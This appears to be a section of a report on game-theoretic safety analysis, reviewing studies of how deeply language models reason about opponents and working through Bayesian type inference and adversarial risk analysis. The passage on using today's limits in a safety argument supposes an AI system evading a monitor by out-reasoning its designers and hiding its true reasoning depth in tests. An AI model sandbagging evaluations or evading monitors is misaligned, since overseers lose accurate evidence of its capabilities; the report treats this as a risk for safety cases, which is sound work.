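*Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with human players in the guessing game to find out how deeply the models reason and how deeply they expect others to. According to HSE University, where the researchers work, they repeated 16 classic experiments, each time telling the model who its opponents were, from first-year economics students to people at academic conferences. Teo puts the models' guesses at around 18, against 37 for people. A guess of 18 makes sense if the others average 27, so the models overestimated people by slightly less than one step of reasoning. The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds* reports that the models in the published version included Llama 4 Maverick, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of GPT-4o.

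Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, asked 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to play against humans, against "other AI models" and against "AI models like you". Each model answered each version 50 times, for 4,200 trials in all. These are the median guesses of five of the models:

| Model | Against humans | Against other AI models | Against AI models "like you" |
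|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 20 | 14.4 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 9 | 7.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 21.8 | 0 | 0 |

In 21 of the 28 models, guesses were clearly lower against AI than against humans, and 12 of those 21 had a median guess of 0 against both "other AI models" and "AI models like you". Kim calls this self-awareness. The results show that the models expect AI opponents to reason more deeply than people, but a model could have learned that stereotype from its training data without having any view of itself. The gap between guesses against the two kinds of AI opponent is a better test of self-awareness, and it averages only 1.15 points among the 21 models. Kim also acknowledges that the wording of the prompts may have affected the answers.

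People make a similar assumption about AI. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), participants played for money in groups of three. More of them chose 0 against ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2 than against other people. Both chatbots chose 50, so any lower guess would have beaten them. Participants who greatly overrated the chatbots still won, and the result alone gave them little reason to change their minds.

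These experiments matter for safety because what a party does depends partly on how deeply it believes the other reasons. A system that overrates its human overseers may expect them to see through a trick that would fool them. Similarly, a person may wrongly trust a chatbot to have foreseen a problem because they overrate its reasoning.

### How deeply they reason

A model's guesses in a famous game are weak evidence of how deeply it reasons, because the game and its analysis appear all over the internet and the model may have memorized the answer. Zhang and Sarkar therefore built one new game and altered three old ones so that the published solutions no longer applied. In one altered game, two players each request an amount from 50 to 70 and receive it. A player who asks for exactly 2 less than the other gets a bonus of 24, and one who asks for exactly 1 less gets a bonus of 8. A level-0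 player asks for 70, a level-1 player for 68, a level-2 player for 66, and so on to 50 at level 10.

They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Qwen 3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B. In one condition the prompt described how deeply the opponent reasons, and in the other the model could look up 30 of the opponent's past moves. The table shows how often the models chose exactly the right move, from the lowest-scoring model to the highest. The second column covers opponents whose choices had little noise.

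| Game | Told the opponent's depth | Shown past moves |
|---|---|---|
| Money request (above) | 49–91% | 81–91% |
| All-pay auction | 54–93% | 10–18% |
| Nash demand game | 49–88% | 0.5–2.5% |
| Five-player ring | 41–87% | 55–66% |

When told the opponent's depth, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest score in every game, but it was within one level of the right answer in at least 91% of trials. It computed each best response correctly but stopped one step early when the required depth exceeded four. This error is small for some purposes, but in the inspection game one step can determine whether the guard is open or closed.

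These results come from prompts that told the models how far to reason. Inferring an opponent's depth of reasoning from its behaviour was much harder in three of the four games, even though the opponents were nearly consistent. Zhang and Sarkar tested nothing beyond level 10 and relied on a single language model to interpret the written reasoning.

Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026), in *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models*, estimated how deeply language models reason without such instructions. They used all 144 games in which two players have two actions each and strictly rank the four outcomes. Using a model that combines level-k reasoning with noisy choice, they placed Llama 3.1, two versions of Qwen 2.5 and human players near level 1, and the reasoning model GPT-OSS at 2.07.

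Ferraz and colleagues also recorded the models' internal activity. They could use it to tell which action a model's own payoffs favoured, but could not identify the opponent's incentive better than chance. This fits level-1 play, which requires no attention to the opponent's payoffs, but it is odd for GPT-OSS, which has a fitted depth of two. The reason may be that they recorded GPT-OSS only after it had finished reasoning. They warn that the fitted depth describes a model's choices and does not show that it reasons more deeply internally. The two versions of Qwen 2.5, one before and one after training to follow instructions, made almost the same choices, apparently through different internal processes.

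Repeated games test whether a model learns about its opponent. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared 411 people with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT 5.1 and GPT OSS 120B at rock-paper-scissors. Each game lasted 300 rounds against one of 15 simple programs with patterns that an attentive player could exploit. The strongest language models won more often than people did. The researchers then used an automated search to find short programs that predicted each player's moves. The best program for Gemini 2.5 Pro kept a more detailed record of the opponent than the best one for humans. Wang and colleagues say that such a program may predict behaviour without matching its real cause.

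Teo found much less adaptation in Qwen 2.5 models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. In a ten-round game about contributing to a shared fund, people gave less over the rounds, but the models' contributions stayed level or rose at every model size. Their contributions did not fall in the last round either, even when the prompt identified it as the last. Teo concludes that a model's size sets its depth of reasoning, which stays the same throughout the game. The paper is a working draft about a single family of models, and the results of Wang and colleagues suggest that its conclusion does not extend to stronger models.

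Most of these models are out of date. ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2 were old when the study of human expectations appeared, and Alibaba has released newer models than Qwen 2.5, including the Qwen 3.6 that Zhang and Sarkar tested. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released successors to the GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 models in these experiments. The figures therefore describe how particular systems behaved, and analysts should not use them as estimates for current ones.

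### Which kind of limit fits powerful AI?

AISI lists how to model limited reasoning as an open research question. Its best guesses about powerful systems come from extrapolating the behaviour of today's models, from Nash equilibria (which assume unlimited computation), and from optimal strategies for agents with limited computation. It asks whether other approaches, perhaps from behavioural economics, would predict "meaningfully different behaviour". It also asks whether debate would have different equilibria under other models of limited reasoning, and what "more capable" should mean when one AI system supervises another.

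The last of these is a practical problem for anyone who wants to predict a future system by increasing the capability of a present one. "More capable" means another step of reasoning in a level-k model, a higher λ in a logit model, and a longer list of strategies in a computational model. These changes lead to different predictions in the inspection game. An operator who goes from level 2 to level 3 closes the guard, while a higher λ makes an operator who expects an output measurement more likely to open it. The experiments so far do not show which change best represents greater capability, since the same model can follow an instruction to reason nine steps ahead and still fail to infer an opponent's depth of reasoning from 30 moves.

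### Using today's limits in a safety argument

Suppose an AI system could evade a monitor only by reasoning four steps about how the monitor's designers think, and in hundreds of tests it has never managed more than two. The argument for including this limit in the model is that a safety case covers a particular system in a particular use, and the system's failures in testing are evidence about what it can do, just as a load test is evidence about a bolt. If the analyst assumes an opponent without limits instead, the factory may pay for protection against something that no existing system can do.

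However, a reasoning limit measured in a test may not last. In Kim's experiment, the median guess against other AI models fell from 50 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0 for GPT-5. A limit can also disappear without a new model, if someone writes a better prompt or allows more time for reasoning. Zhang and Sarkar report very different scores for two ways of giving a model information about its opponent, so a test that used only the harder way would have made the models look much more limited than they were. A system with a reason to appear harmless also might not show its full depth of reasoning in a test.

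Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different claims. Observed limits can support a claim about the tested version, with the tools and reasoning time it had in the tests. A claim about its successor needs new tests. Before relying on a limit, the analyst should calculate the risk at every depth from zero to several steps beyond the deepest reasoning seen, and over a similar range of λ. The harmful act may be most attractive somewhere between the observed depth and perfect rationality, so checking only those two cases is not enough. If the risk meets the target throughout the range, the safety case does not need the observed limit. If the risk exceeds the target at some depth the system has not yet reached, the analyst should state the limit as an assumption in the safety case and list the system changes or new test results that would invalidate the case.

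## Inferring goals, information and rationality from behaviour

The earlier sections predicted a party's behaviour from its goals, beliefs and way of reasoning. An analyst often sees only the behaviour and must infer the rest. This is harder because very different parties can behave in the same way, and watching them for longer does not always reveal the difference.

### Updating over types

1. List the types that the party might plausibly be.
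2. Give each type a prior probability. Use records of how common it is if they exist, and otherwise ask people who know the party (*elicitation*). Hold some probability back for types not on the list.
3. For each type, estimate the probability of the behaviour that the party actually showed.
4. Update by Bayes' rule: multiply each prior by the probability from step 3, then divide by the sum of these products.
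5. Check whether the listed types explain the behaviour well. If they all made it unlikely, the list is probably missing something.

Suppose an operator has heard a rumour that the inspector will measure output, and the inspector finds the guard closed. Payroll records show how many operators earn a flat wage, but nobody keeps records of tip-offs, so the prior probability of a tip-off has to be elicited. In the table below, the probabilities of a closed guard for the first three types come from the logit rule with λ = 3 and the earlier payoffs. The other numbers are illustrative.

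| Type of operator | Prior | Probability of a closed guard | Probability after the visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earns more for a fast run, trusts the rumour | 50% | 3% | 4% |
| Earns a flat wage, trusts the rumour | 15% | 77% | 27% |
| Earns more for a fast run, knows from a tip-off that it is a guard check | 5% | 100% | 12% |
| Closes the guard out of habit | 20% | 95% | 45% |
| Not on the list | 10% | 50% | 12% |

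Finding the guard closed on one visit nearly rules out the first type but does little to separate habit from a tip-off. Nine more visits with the same result would not separate them much better. Even if the tip-off comes every time, ten closed guards are 60% as likely under habit as under tip-offs, so the analyst would still put the probability of tip-offs at about 28%.

The same ten visits would cut the probability of an unlisted type from 10% to about 0.05%. It falls that far because of the 50% in the table, which was a guess about people the analyst had not thought of. An unlisted type might close the guard every time an inspector comes. It is safer to assume that unlisted types fit the evidence as well as the best type on the list, so that their probability does not shrink merely because the listed types fit well.

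### Preferences and precision

Doubling every utility in the logit rule has the same effect as doubling λ, so two types can fit any number of observations equally well. If keeping the guard closed is worth 1 more to an operator than opening it, and λ = 2, the operator opens it 11.9% of the time. The same is true if keeping it closed is worth 2 more and λ = 1. Statisticians call a model *unidentifiable* when different versions of it give the observed data the same probability.

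The difference matters once precision changes. Suppose the factory introduces a checklist that raises λ to 4 for everybody. The first operator then opens the guard 1.8% of the time and the second 0.03%, so an analyst who mistook one operator for the other would misestimate the rate by a factor of about fifty. If the checklist instead doubled each operator's λ, the two would still behave identically. The analyst therefore needs to know both the initial precision and how a change affects it.

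### Why simplicity does not settle the matter

When two theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually choose the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) argued in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this does not work for separating an agent's goals from its rationality.

An agent can be modelled as a *reward function* R, which represents what it wants, and a *planner* p, which turns R into behaviour and contains all the agent's biases and mistakes. The agent's *policy* π is what it does in every possible situation. A pair (p, R) fits the agent if p(R) = π. For any reward function, some planner produces π, so even an observer who knows the whole policy cannot tell from it which reward function the agent has, and observing more behaviour cannot help.

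Armstrong and Mindermann then measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Three absurd accounts of the operator turn out to be among the simplest:

- The operator wants nothing and follows a fixed script.
- The operator is perfectly rational and wants only to do exactly what they do.
- The operator hates everything they do and always picks the worst option by their own standards.

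Each account consists of a description of the operator's behaviour plus a few lines of code. No account that fits the behaviour can be much shorter, because running its planner on its reward function produces that behaviour.

If a sensible account (p, R) fits the behaviour, so does one of about the same length that reverses both p and R, describing an agent that wants the opposite and is wrong in the opposite way. The logit rule has the same symmetry, since changing the signs of both λ and the utilities leaves every choice probability unchanged. Simplicity alone therefore does not make an operator who wants to keep their hands more likely than one who wants to lose them and is very bad at achieving it.

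The length of a program depends on the programming language, so in a sufficiently contrived language the sensible account could be the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also only conjecture that sensible accounts are more complex than the absurd ones, though the mirror image does not depend on this conjecture. Their evidence is that a sensible account would have to quantify a great many biases. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine.

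Armstrong and Mindermann also offer a reply. People constantly judge each other's wants and mistakes, and they often agree, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. The paper calls these *normative assumptions* and suggests that a few, with enough data, might be sufficient. For the factory, it would help a great deal to assume that operators do not want to be injured and usually do better than chance at getting what they want. Both assumptions are reasonable and rule out the mirror image. They are less safe to make about an attacker, or about an AI system whose goals came out of training in ways that its developers do not fully understand.

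A follow-up post, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, compares this with physics. If two physical theories make exactly the same predictions, data will never change their relative probability, but it doesn't matter in practice which one an engineer uses. Similarly, an analyst who only wanted to predict an agent that never changed wouldn't need to know which account of its goals was right. The difference matters in safety analysis because safety measures often change how people reason. Training that corrected an ordinary operator's mistakes would make the press safer, but it would help the mirror-image operator get hurt.

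### A bargaining failure that data cannot prevent

Clifton (2021) explains in *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings*, a working paper for the Center on Long-Term Risk, that the ambiguity is worse when the parties reason about each other. There is more to model because each party has a model of the other. Parties may also hide their type on purpose, for example by turning down a bad deal to look stubborn.

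Clifton's example is the *ultimatum game*. A Proposer offers a Responder a share of a pot of money. The Responder can accept the split or refuse it, in which case neither gets anything. A Responder who cared only about the money would accept any positive offer, but in experiments people often refuse unfair ones. They may dislike unfairness in itself, or want a reputation for refusing bad offers.

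In the model, the Responder considers any share *s* below 0.4 unfair. Accepting an unfair share is worth *s* − *F*, where *F* is the dislike of unfairness, and refusing it is worth *I*, the gain expected in later games. The Responder therefore accepts an unfair share only if *s* is greater than *F* + *I*. Clifton compares two types:

| Type | *F* | *I* | Accepts in ordinary games | Accepts if there are no later games |
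|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares about fairness | 0.15 | 0.05 | More than 0.20 | More than 0.15 |
| Cares about reputation | 0.05 | 0.15 | More than 0.20 | More than 0.05 |

A Proposer who watches a thousand ordinary games learns nothing about the Responder's type, because both types make the same choice every time. Suppose the two then play one game that both know is their last. Either type would accept an offer just above 0.15, which leaves the Proposer with about 0.85. An offer just above 0.05 leaves about 0.95, but only a Responder who cares about reputation would accept it. A Proposer who began 90% sure that the Responder is this type is still 90% sure, and so makes the low offer, because its expected payoff of 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 is slightly higher than 0.85. If the Responder cares about fairness instead, the Responder rejects the offer and both get nothing.

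Clifton admits tilting the example towards a bad outcome. The low offer is worth making only if the Proposer is more than 89.5% sure (0.85/0.95), so a slightly less confident Proposer would have made the safe offer. The example is still a good warning, because the outcome depended on a prior that no number of ordinary games would have corrected. The factory could make the same mistake if it cancelled inspections after years of closed guards, because only the operators who feared for their hands, rather than the inspector, would keep the guards closed.

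Clifton suggests choosing priors carefully and making sure that agents consider every model that fits. Another remedy, if the Proposer can test the Responder first, is to offer 0.10 in a one-off game. One type refuses this offer and the other accepts it, so the response would reveal the Responder's type.

### When a machine should defer to a human who makes mistakes

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) study what they call the *AI-assistance game*, in which a machine has to learn a human's type before deciding whether to ask for permission. The type consists of the human's taste, which is a utility for every option, and the random errors they make when choosing.

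The machine sees a set of the human's past choices between pairs of options and updates its beliefs about their taste by Bayes' rule. It then considers replacing the status quo with some new option. It can go ahead, do nothing, or defer to the human, who either allows the change or switches the machine off. The machine's only aim is to do what is best by the human's true taste. These are its best decisions:

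| | Machine is certain of the human's taste | Machine is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Human never errs | Deferring is as good as the best alternative | Deferring is always best |
| Human sometimes errs | Deferring is never best | It depends on the numbers |

A simplified case with two possible values shows why. Suppose the status quo is worth 0 to the human, and the machine thinks that the new option is worth 3 with probability 0.6 and −3 with probability 0.4. Going ahead has an expected value of 0.6. If the human picks the better option with probability *q*, deferring is worth

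0.6 × 3*q* − 0.4 × 3(1 − *q*) = 3*q* − 1.2.

The machine should therefore defer if *q* is above 0.6. If it were certain that the new option was worth 3, it would expect 3 from going ahead and 3*q* from asking, so it would never ask a human who might get it wrong.

Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which a machine learned from 30 error-prone human choices. A machine that kept only its best guess about the human's taste never deferred. Three methods that also tracked uncertainty led to decisions fairly similar to one another. But the simulated humans made exactly the kind of errors that the machine's model of them assumed, so the simulations could not show what happens if that model is wrong.

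Choices in this model depend only on the utility difference divided by the size of the errors, so, as with the logit rule, the two cannot be inferred separately from choices alone. Benavoli and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by assuming that everyone knows how large the errors are. The assumption does little harm if the human is equally careful throughout, because the machine can then learn the error rate it needs from past choices. But suppose the human hurried through the training questions and would review a real decision carefully. A machine that expected *q* to be 0.55, as in the hurried answers, would go ahead without asking, although at the true value of 0.9 deferring would be worth 1.5 instead of 0.6.

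Conflicting goals can also look like errors. Benavoli and colleagues prove that people forced to choose between options they cannot compare will seem less rational than they are, because they may choose differently each time. An operator who cares about both speed and safety may open the guard on some days and close it on others, and the analyst may wrongly conclude that the operator is careless. Letting people answer "I can't choose" would help analysts distinguish conflicting goals from errors.

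The human in this game has no reason to make misleading choices, because the machine works toward the same goal, but an operator facing an inspector may have many reasons to mislead.

### When learning through play works

Parties who meet repeatedly can learn about each other. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that this learning succeeds when a party's prior contains what they called a *grain of truth*, meaning that it gives some probability to everything that can actually happen in the game. If a party with such a prior updates by Bayes' rule, its forecasts of future play become accurate. If every party also chooses best responses to its forecasts, play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

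The grain of truth in a prior can be small. Suppose an inspector gives 1% to the truth and 99% to a rival theory under which each observation is half as likely. After seven observations the truth is more probable than the rival, and after fourteen it is about 165 times as probable. If the inspector gives the truth a prior of zero, however, no number of observations will raise it.

Accurate forecasts are of limited use for safety because they cover only situations that arise in the course of play. The inspector who announced every guard check, for example, could predict perfectly that guards would be closed and still be wrong about unannounced visits. A factory considering a change to its inspection regime needs to know what would happen in situations that play has not reached.

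John Nachbar later showed that the condition is also hard to meet, because parties often cannot both keep a grain of truth about each other and choose best responses after every possible course of events. In 2022 Thomas Norman answered that they only need to choose best responses along the course that play actually takes, but he found that the conflict remains in a class of games called *MM\**.

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, extends these results to AI agents that do not choose exact best responses. Kang's agent draws one theory of its opponent at random, in proportion to its current probabilities, and plays a best response to that theory. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the most it can lose compared with an exact best response to its beliefs is the probability that two such draws would differ. If it gives 90% to one theory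 and 10% to another, this limit is 1 − 0.9² − 0.1² = 0.18. The loss disappears as evidence concentrates the agent's probabilities on theories with the same best response as the true one. Kang proves that play then comes close to a Nash equilibrium, provided each agent has a finite list of theories that includes the true one and the game is not MM\*.

The second proviso excludes the factory case. In an MM\* game, each party can guarantee itself more by randomising than it would get by committing to a fixed action that the other can respond to. With the payoffs in the first inspection table, either party gets at most 1 by committing but can guarantee itself 1.5 by randomising. Many safety problems have this structure, because an inspector wants to look where the problem is and the other party wants the problem to be somewhere else. Kang's theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that such parties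 will learn to predict each other.

Kang tested the theory with Qwen 3.5-27B, a small language model from Alibaba, which played against copies of itself in five repeated games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each setting had 20 runs of at least 200 rounds. The model either answered directly, predicted the opponent's next move and then responded, or followed the full procedure of inferring a strategy and planning ahead. Kang reports that, consistent with the theory, predicting one move ahead could be enough to reach some equilibrium, but sustaining cooperation took the full procedure.

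The tests gave the agents a lot of help. The model picked the opponent's strategy from a short list, which Kang had designed so that observation would rule out the wrong strategies, and the best response came from simulating a fixed set of candidate plans. The experiment shows that inference works when a well-designed list includes the opponent's actual strategy, but a safety analyst has to write the list without knowing whether it does.

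### How to separate the types

More data of the same kind will not distinguish types that behave identically, so the analyst needs a situation in which they would behave differently.

Changing the stakes by a known amount can separate preferences from precision. Suppose an operator opens the guard on 11.9% of runs, and the factory then offers €15 for each fast run. If the operator now opens the guard on 73% of runs, the logit rule implies that keeping it closed had been worth €10 to the operator. If the figure is only 38%, the rule implies that keeping it closed had been worth €20 and that the operator chooses less precisely than in the first case. The calculation assumes that the operator is equally precise at both levels of pay, and testing a third level would help to check this.

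Changing what the party knows can separate goals from information. After the first visit, three of the listed types were still plausible explanations for the closed guard. Two changes would tell them apart at the next guard check that rumour describes as an output measurement:

| Type | Add a bonus for output | Stop the tip-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Earns a flat wage | Opens | Stays closed |
| Knows from a tip-off | Stays closed | Opens |
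| Habit | Stays closed | Stays closed |

The factory should not try this on a live press, but it could use a simulator or ask operators what they would do in each situation, including ones that never arise in normal work. Answers to hypothetical questions are weaker evidence than real choices, and a party that recognises a test may behave differently.

Independent evidence about goals avoids some of these problems. An analyst can learn from payroll records, without any experiment, that an operator earns a flat wage. Someone's messages to a friend may be better evidence of what they want than their conduct in front of an inspector. For an AI system, the analyst can look at what its developers rewarded in training, although the system may not have learned the goal they intended. Such evidence is most useful if the party did not produce it with the analyst in mind.

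If several types still fit the observed behaviour, the analyst should keep them all, record which probabilities came from evidence and which from the prior, and calculate the risk under each type.

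## Calculating risk when the other party's type is uncertain

When several types still fit a party's behaviour, the analyst can calculate the risk from each type and weight it by how probable that type is:

P(harm | d) = Σ_τ P(τ) × P(harm | τ, d).

Here *d* is the safeguard, τ runs over the types, and P(τ) is the probability that the analyst gives each type after weighing the evidence. The last factor can be split further by what the party does:

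P(harm | τ, d) = Σ_a P(a | τ, d) × P(harm | a, d),

where *a* runs over the party's possible acts. The safeguard appears in both parts. A better lock makes a burglar who tries the door less likely to get in, which changes P(harm | a, d). A burglar who notices the lock may not try the door at all, which changes P(a | τ, d). An analyst who takes the number of attempts on the old door and multiplies it by the failure rate of the new lock has updated only one of the two. El-Amine (2021), in *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models*, notes that people often make this mistake even in national security, as the critics of the US bioterrorism assessment complained.

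A type includes the party's beliefs, so the analyst can define types as they are before the safeguard and include in each one how the party would react to new information. A safeguard that changes a belief then doesn't change the party's type, and P(τ) stays the same unless the safeguard affects which parties get involved. For example, strict monitoring may deter thieves from applying for a job.

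### Adversarial risk analysis

David Rios Insua, Jesus Rios and David Banks proposed *adversarial risk analysis* in 2009 as a way to work out P(a | τ, d). The analyst advises one party, the defender, and treats the opponent's act as an unknown quantity like any other. There is no need to find an equilibrium or to assume that the opponent knows what the defender believes. Joshi and colleagues and El-Amine set out the procedure in much the same way:

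1. Write down the opponent's decision as the opponent would see it: the available acts, what each might lead to, and how much the opponent would like each result.
2. Put a probability distribution on everything in that decision that the defender does not know, chiefly the opponent's utilities and the opponent's own probabilities.
3. Draw one value for each unknown, and find the act with the highest expected utility for an opponent with those values.
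4. Repeat step 3 many times. The share of draws in which the opponent chooses act *a* is the estimate of P(a | d).
5. Use these probabilities to calculate the defender's expected utility under safeguard *d*.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for every other safeguard, and choose the best one.

If the opponent cannot see the safeguard, step 2 also needs a distribution for what the opponent expects the defender to do, and perhaps for further levels of belief. Banks and colleagues suggest stopping at the first level where the defender has no information, and using a distribution there that favours no particular answer.

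If the opponent sees the defence before acting, each draw works like one of Harsanyi's types and the distribution works like a prior over those types, so the defender's best choice under this method is the same as in a Bayesian game. If both sides act at the same time, the two methods can lead to different choices.

### An illustrative example

Suppose the factory's head office gives temporary staff access to customer records, and the harmful event is a leak. The numbers are illustrative. One in ten temporary workers is an opportunist, who would sell the records if it seemed worth the risk. The other nine would never sell them, but each has a 0.1% chance of leaking some by accident. Monitoring software detects and blocks 80% of attempts to copy the records, and every copy that gets through causes a leak.

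The opportunist gains 1 if the attempt goes undetected and loses *L* if the software catches it. Head office thinks *L* is equally likely to be 1 or 3. It also does not know what chance of detection, *q*, the opportunist expects. Suppose it thinks every value of *q* from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

An attempt is worth (1 − *q*) − *Lq* to the opportunist, which is positive if *q* is below 1/(1 + *L*). Four draws might come out like this:

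| *L* | *q* | Value of an attempt | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.36 | Attacks |
| 3 | 0.32 | −0.28 | Refrains |
| 1 | 0.71 | −0.42 | Refrains |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.60 | Attacks |

Here the exact answer is easy to find. An opportunist with *L* = 1 attacks if *q* is below 1/2, and one with *L* = 3 attacks if *q* is below 1/4. The probability of an attack is therefore (50% + 25%)/2 = 37.5%. The software misses a fifth of attempts, so the risk of a leak from an opportunist is 37.5% × 20% = 7.5%. The risk from a temporary worker whose type is unknown is

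10% × 7.5% + 90% × 0.1% = 0.84%.

The table compares this with three changes:

| | Opportunist attacks | Attack succeeds | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection is 80% | 37.5% | 20% | 0.84% |
| Detection rises to 90%, but opportunists don't know | 37.5% | 10% | 0.465% |
| Detection stays at 80%, and opportunists become convinced that it is above 50% | 0% | 20% | 0.09% |
| Detection falls to 20%, and opportunists find out | 100% | 80% | 8.09% |

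Convincing the opportunists reduces the risk much more than improving the software in secret does. In the last row, an analyst who kept the old attack rate of 37.5% would calculate a risk of 3.09%, less than half the true risk.

Telling people how well a safeguard works can increase risk. Suppose the software detects only 30% of attempts, and head office publishes this figure. Everyone now believes that *q* is 0.3, so the opportunists with *L* = 1 all attack and those with *L* = 3 all refrain. The attack rate rises from 37.5% to 50%, and the total risk from 2.7% to 3.6%, because some of the people deterred before the announcement had been overestimating the software.

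*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026) studies a defender who bluffs by leaking selected information about a computer network to give attackers false beliefs about where its defences are. In the model, the defender knows the resulting distribution of beliefs because the defender designed the deception. This is a strong assumption, since attackers may distrust a leak or learn the truth another way. If head office had software that caught 20% of attempts and claimed that it caught 60%, the risk would be 0.09% while people believed the claim and 8.09% once they learned the truth. A safety case that depends on deterrence therefore needs continuing evidence of what people believe, as well as tests of the software.

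### What the example takes for granted

The even spread of *q* describes head office's uncertainty about the opportunist's estimate, not the opportunist's own uncertainty about the detection rate. An opportunist who thought every detection rate from 0 to 1 equally likely would expect to be caught half the time. This person would never attack if *L* = 3 and would be indifferent if *L* = 1. An analyst who confused the two uncertainties would calculate the wrong attack rate.

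With an even spread, the result still depends on the range chosen. If head office thought *q* lay between 0 and 0.5, the attack rate would double to 75%, and the total risk would be 1.59%. If it thought *q* lay between 0.6 and 1, there would be no attacks.

Deterrence works perfectly in the table only because head office ruled out any value of *L* below 1. An opportunist with little to lose, say *L* = 0.5, would attack whenever *q* was below two thirds. The analyst should therefore check the most extreme values the opponent could plausibly have before claiming that nobody will attack.

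The word "detection" also covers several events. Joshi and colleagues point out that an organisation may discover a leak without identifying the person responsible, who can then do it again. In the example, detection both blocks the copy and identifies the culprit. If the software only identified the culprit afterwards, it would deter just as many people, but every attack would succeed and the total risk would be 3.84%.

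### Aleatory, epistemic and concept uncertainty

Banks and colleagues divide the defender's uncertainty into three parts, following work by Merrick and Parnell:

- *Aleatory uncertainty* is about the outcome once everyone has chosen. In the example, it is whether the software happens to catch a particular attempt.
- *Epistemic uncertainty* is about facts that the defender does not know, such as *L* and *q*. The share of opportunists and the true detection rate belong here too, if head office is unsure of them.
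- *Concept uncertainty* is about how the opponent makes decisions. The opportunist may compare expected gains and losses, act on impulse, or try to work out what head office expects.

More data can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but even if head office knew the detection rate exactly, it would not know whether the next attempt will get through.

Concept uncertainty is the easiest to overlook, because an analyst who writes down a formula for the opponent has already assumed how the opponent decides. Banks and colleagues handle it by assigning probabilities to several ways the opponent might decide. For example, a defender might give probability 1/3 each to an opponent who seeks an equilibrium, one who does not think strategically, and one who responds as if the defender were non-strategic.

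Suppose a fifth of opportunists act on impulse and attack half the time, whatever they think the software can do. The overall attack rate is then 0.8 × 37.5% + 0.2 × 50% = 40%, and the total risk is 0.89% instead of 0.84%. The difference is larger after head office has convinced everyone that detection is above 50%, because the impulsive opportunists keep attacking. The risk is then 0.29% instead of 0.09%. A mistake about how people decide can therefore greatly change the predicted benefit of a safeguard, even if it barely changes today's risk estimate.

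One way to look for such mistakes is to keep the safeguard fixed and change the opponent's decision rule. *Beyond Best Response* (2026) does this with a defence strategy designed for an attacker with logit noise. It tests the strategy against other attackers, including one whose errors follow a bell curve, one who best responds to a defender acting at random, and one who accepts any option within a fixed margin of the best. In a pessimistic version, the last attacker always picks the acceptable option that hurts the defender most.

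### Is it worth the trouble?

The main alternative is to use a single best guess for each unknown. In the example, *L* averages 2 and *q* averages 0.5. An opportunist with those values would expect to lose 0.5 from an attempt and would never attack. The best guesses therefore give a risk of 0.09%, compared with 0.84% from the full calculation, because they leave out the opportunists who differ from the average, and nearly all the danger comes from them.

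*Adversarial classification* (2018) compared the two approaches by simulating a classifier that must recognise malicious items after an attacker has disguised them. When the classifier assumed the wrong value for the attacker's estimate of the chance of being caught, it was more robust if it used a distribution around that value than if it treated the value as exact. In *Adversarial Graph Traversal* (2026), a traveller must choose a route, such as one for a convoy through a city, while an opponent of unknown type makes some routes worse. The traveller did better with adversarial risk analysis in a designed experiment. Both studies simulated the opponents, so the results show the value of allowing for uncertainty, but not that analysts can choose realistic distributions for real attackers.

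The method can also require a lot of computation. El-Amine considers a defender and an attacker who each divide their resources among several targets in increments of a tenth. Going from two targets to five raises the number of options for each side from 11 to 1,001, and the full calculation from over a million steps to about 10 quadrillion. El-Amine reduces the computation with an algorithm that runs most of its simulations on the options that look most promising. The most extensive application El-Amine found was a real project for a railway operator worried about pickpockets and fare dodgers, where the opponent's only choice was whether to steal.

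### Which figure to report

A single number hides where the risk comes from. In the example, opportunists account for almost 90% of the 0.84%, and the share of opportunists is probably the least certain input. Here are four figures that head office could report for the same software:

| Figure | Value | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over all types | 0.84% | That most of the risk comes from a tenth of the workers |
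| Mean over the riskiest fifth of workers | 3.8% | The other four fifths |
| Range if opportunists are 1% to 30% of workers | 0.17% to 2.3% | Which end of the range is more likely |
| Worst type | 7.5% | How rare that type is |

The mean is the right figure for comparing costs and benefits over many workers if the prior is sound. The range is less misleading if the prior is mostly guesswork, and it is more useful if the analyst also gives the point at which the decision changes. With a target of 1%, the software is good enough as long as opportunists make up less than about 12% of temporary workers. A manager may find it easier to judge whether the share is below that threshold than to supply an exact prior.

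The risk for the worst type can be calculated without a prior, and a system that meets its target for that type meets it under any prior. However, the worst figure depends on how finely the analyst divides the types. The risk is 7.5% for opportunists as a group, but 20% for those who think the software never works and therefore always attack. A reviewer should check whether someone has lowered the worst figure by merging a dangerous type with a milder one.

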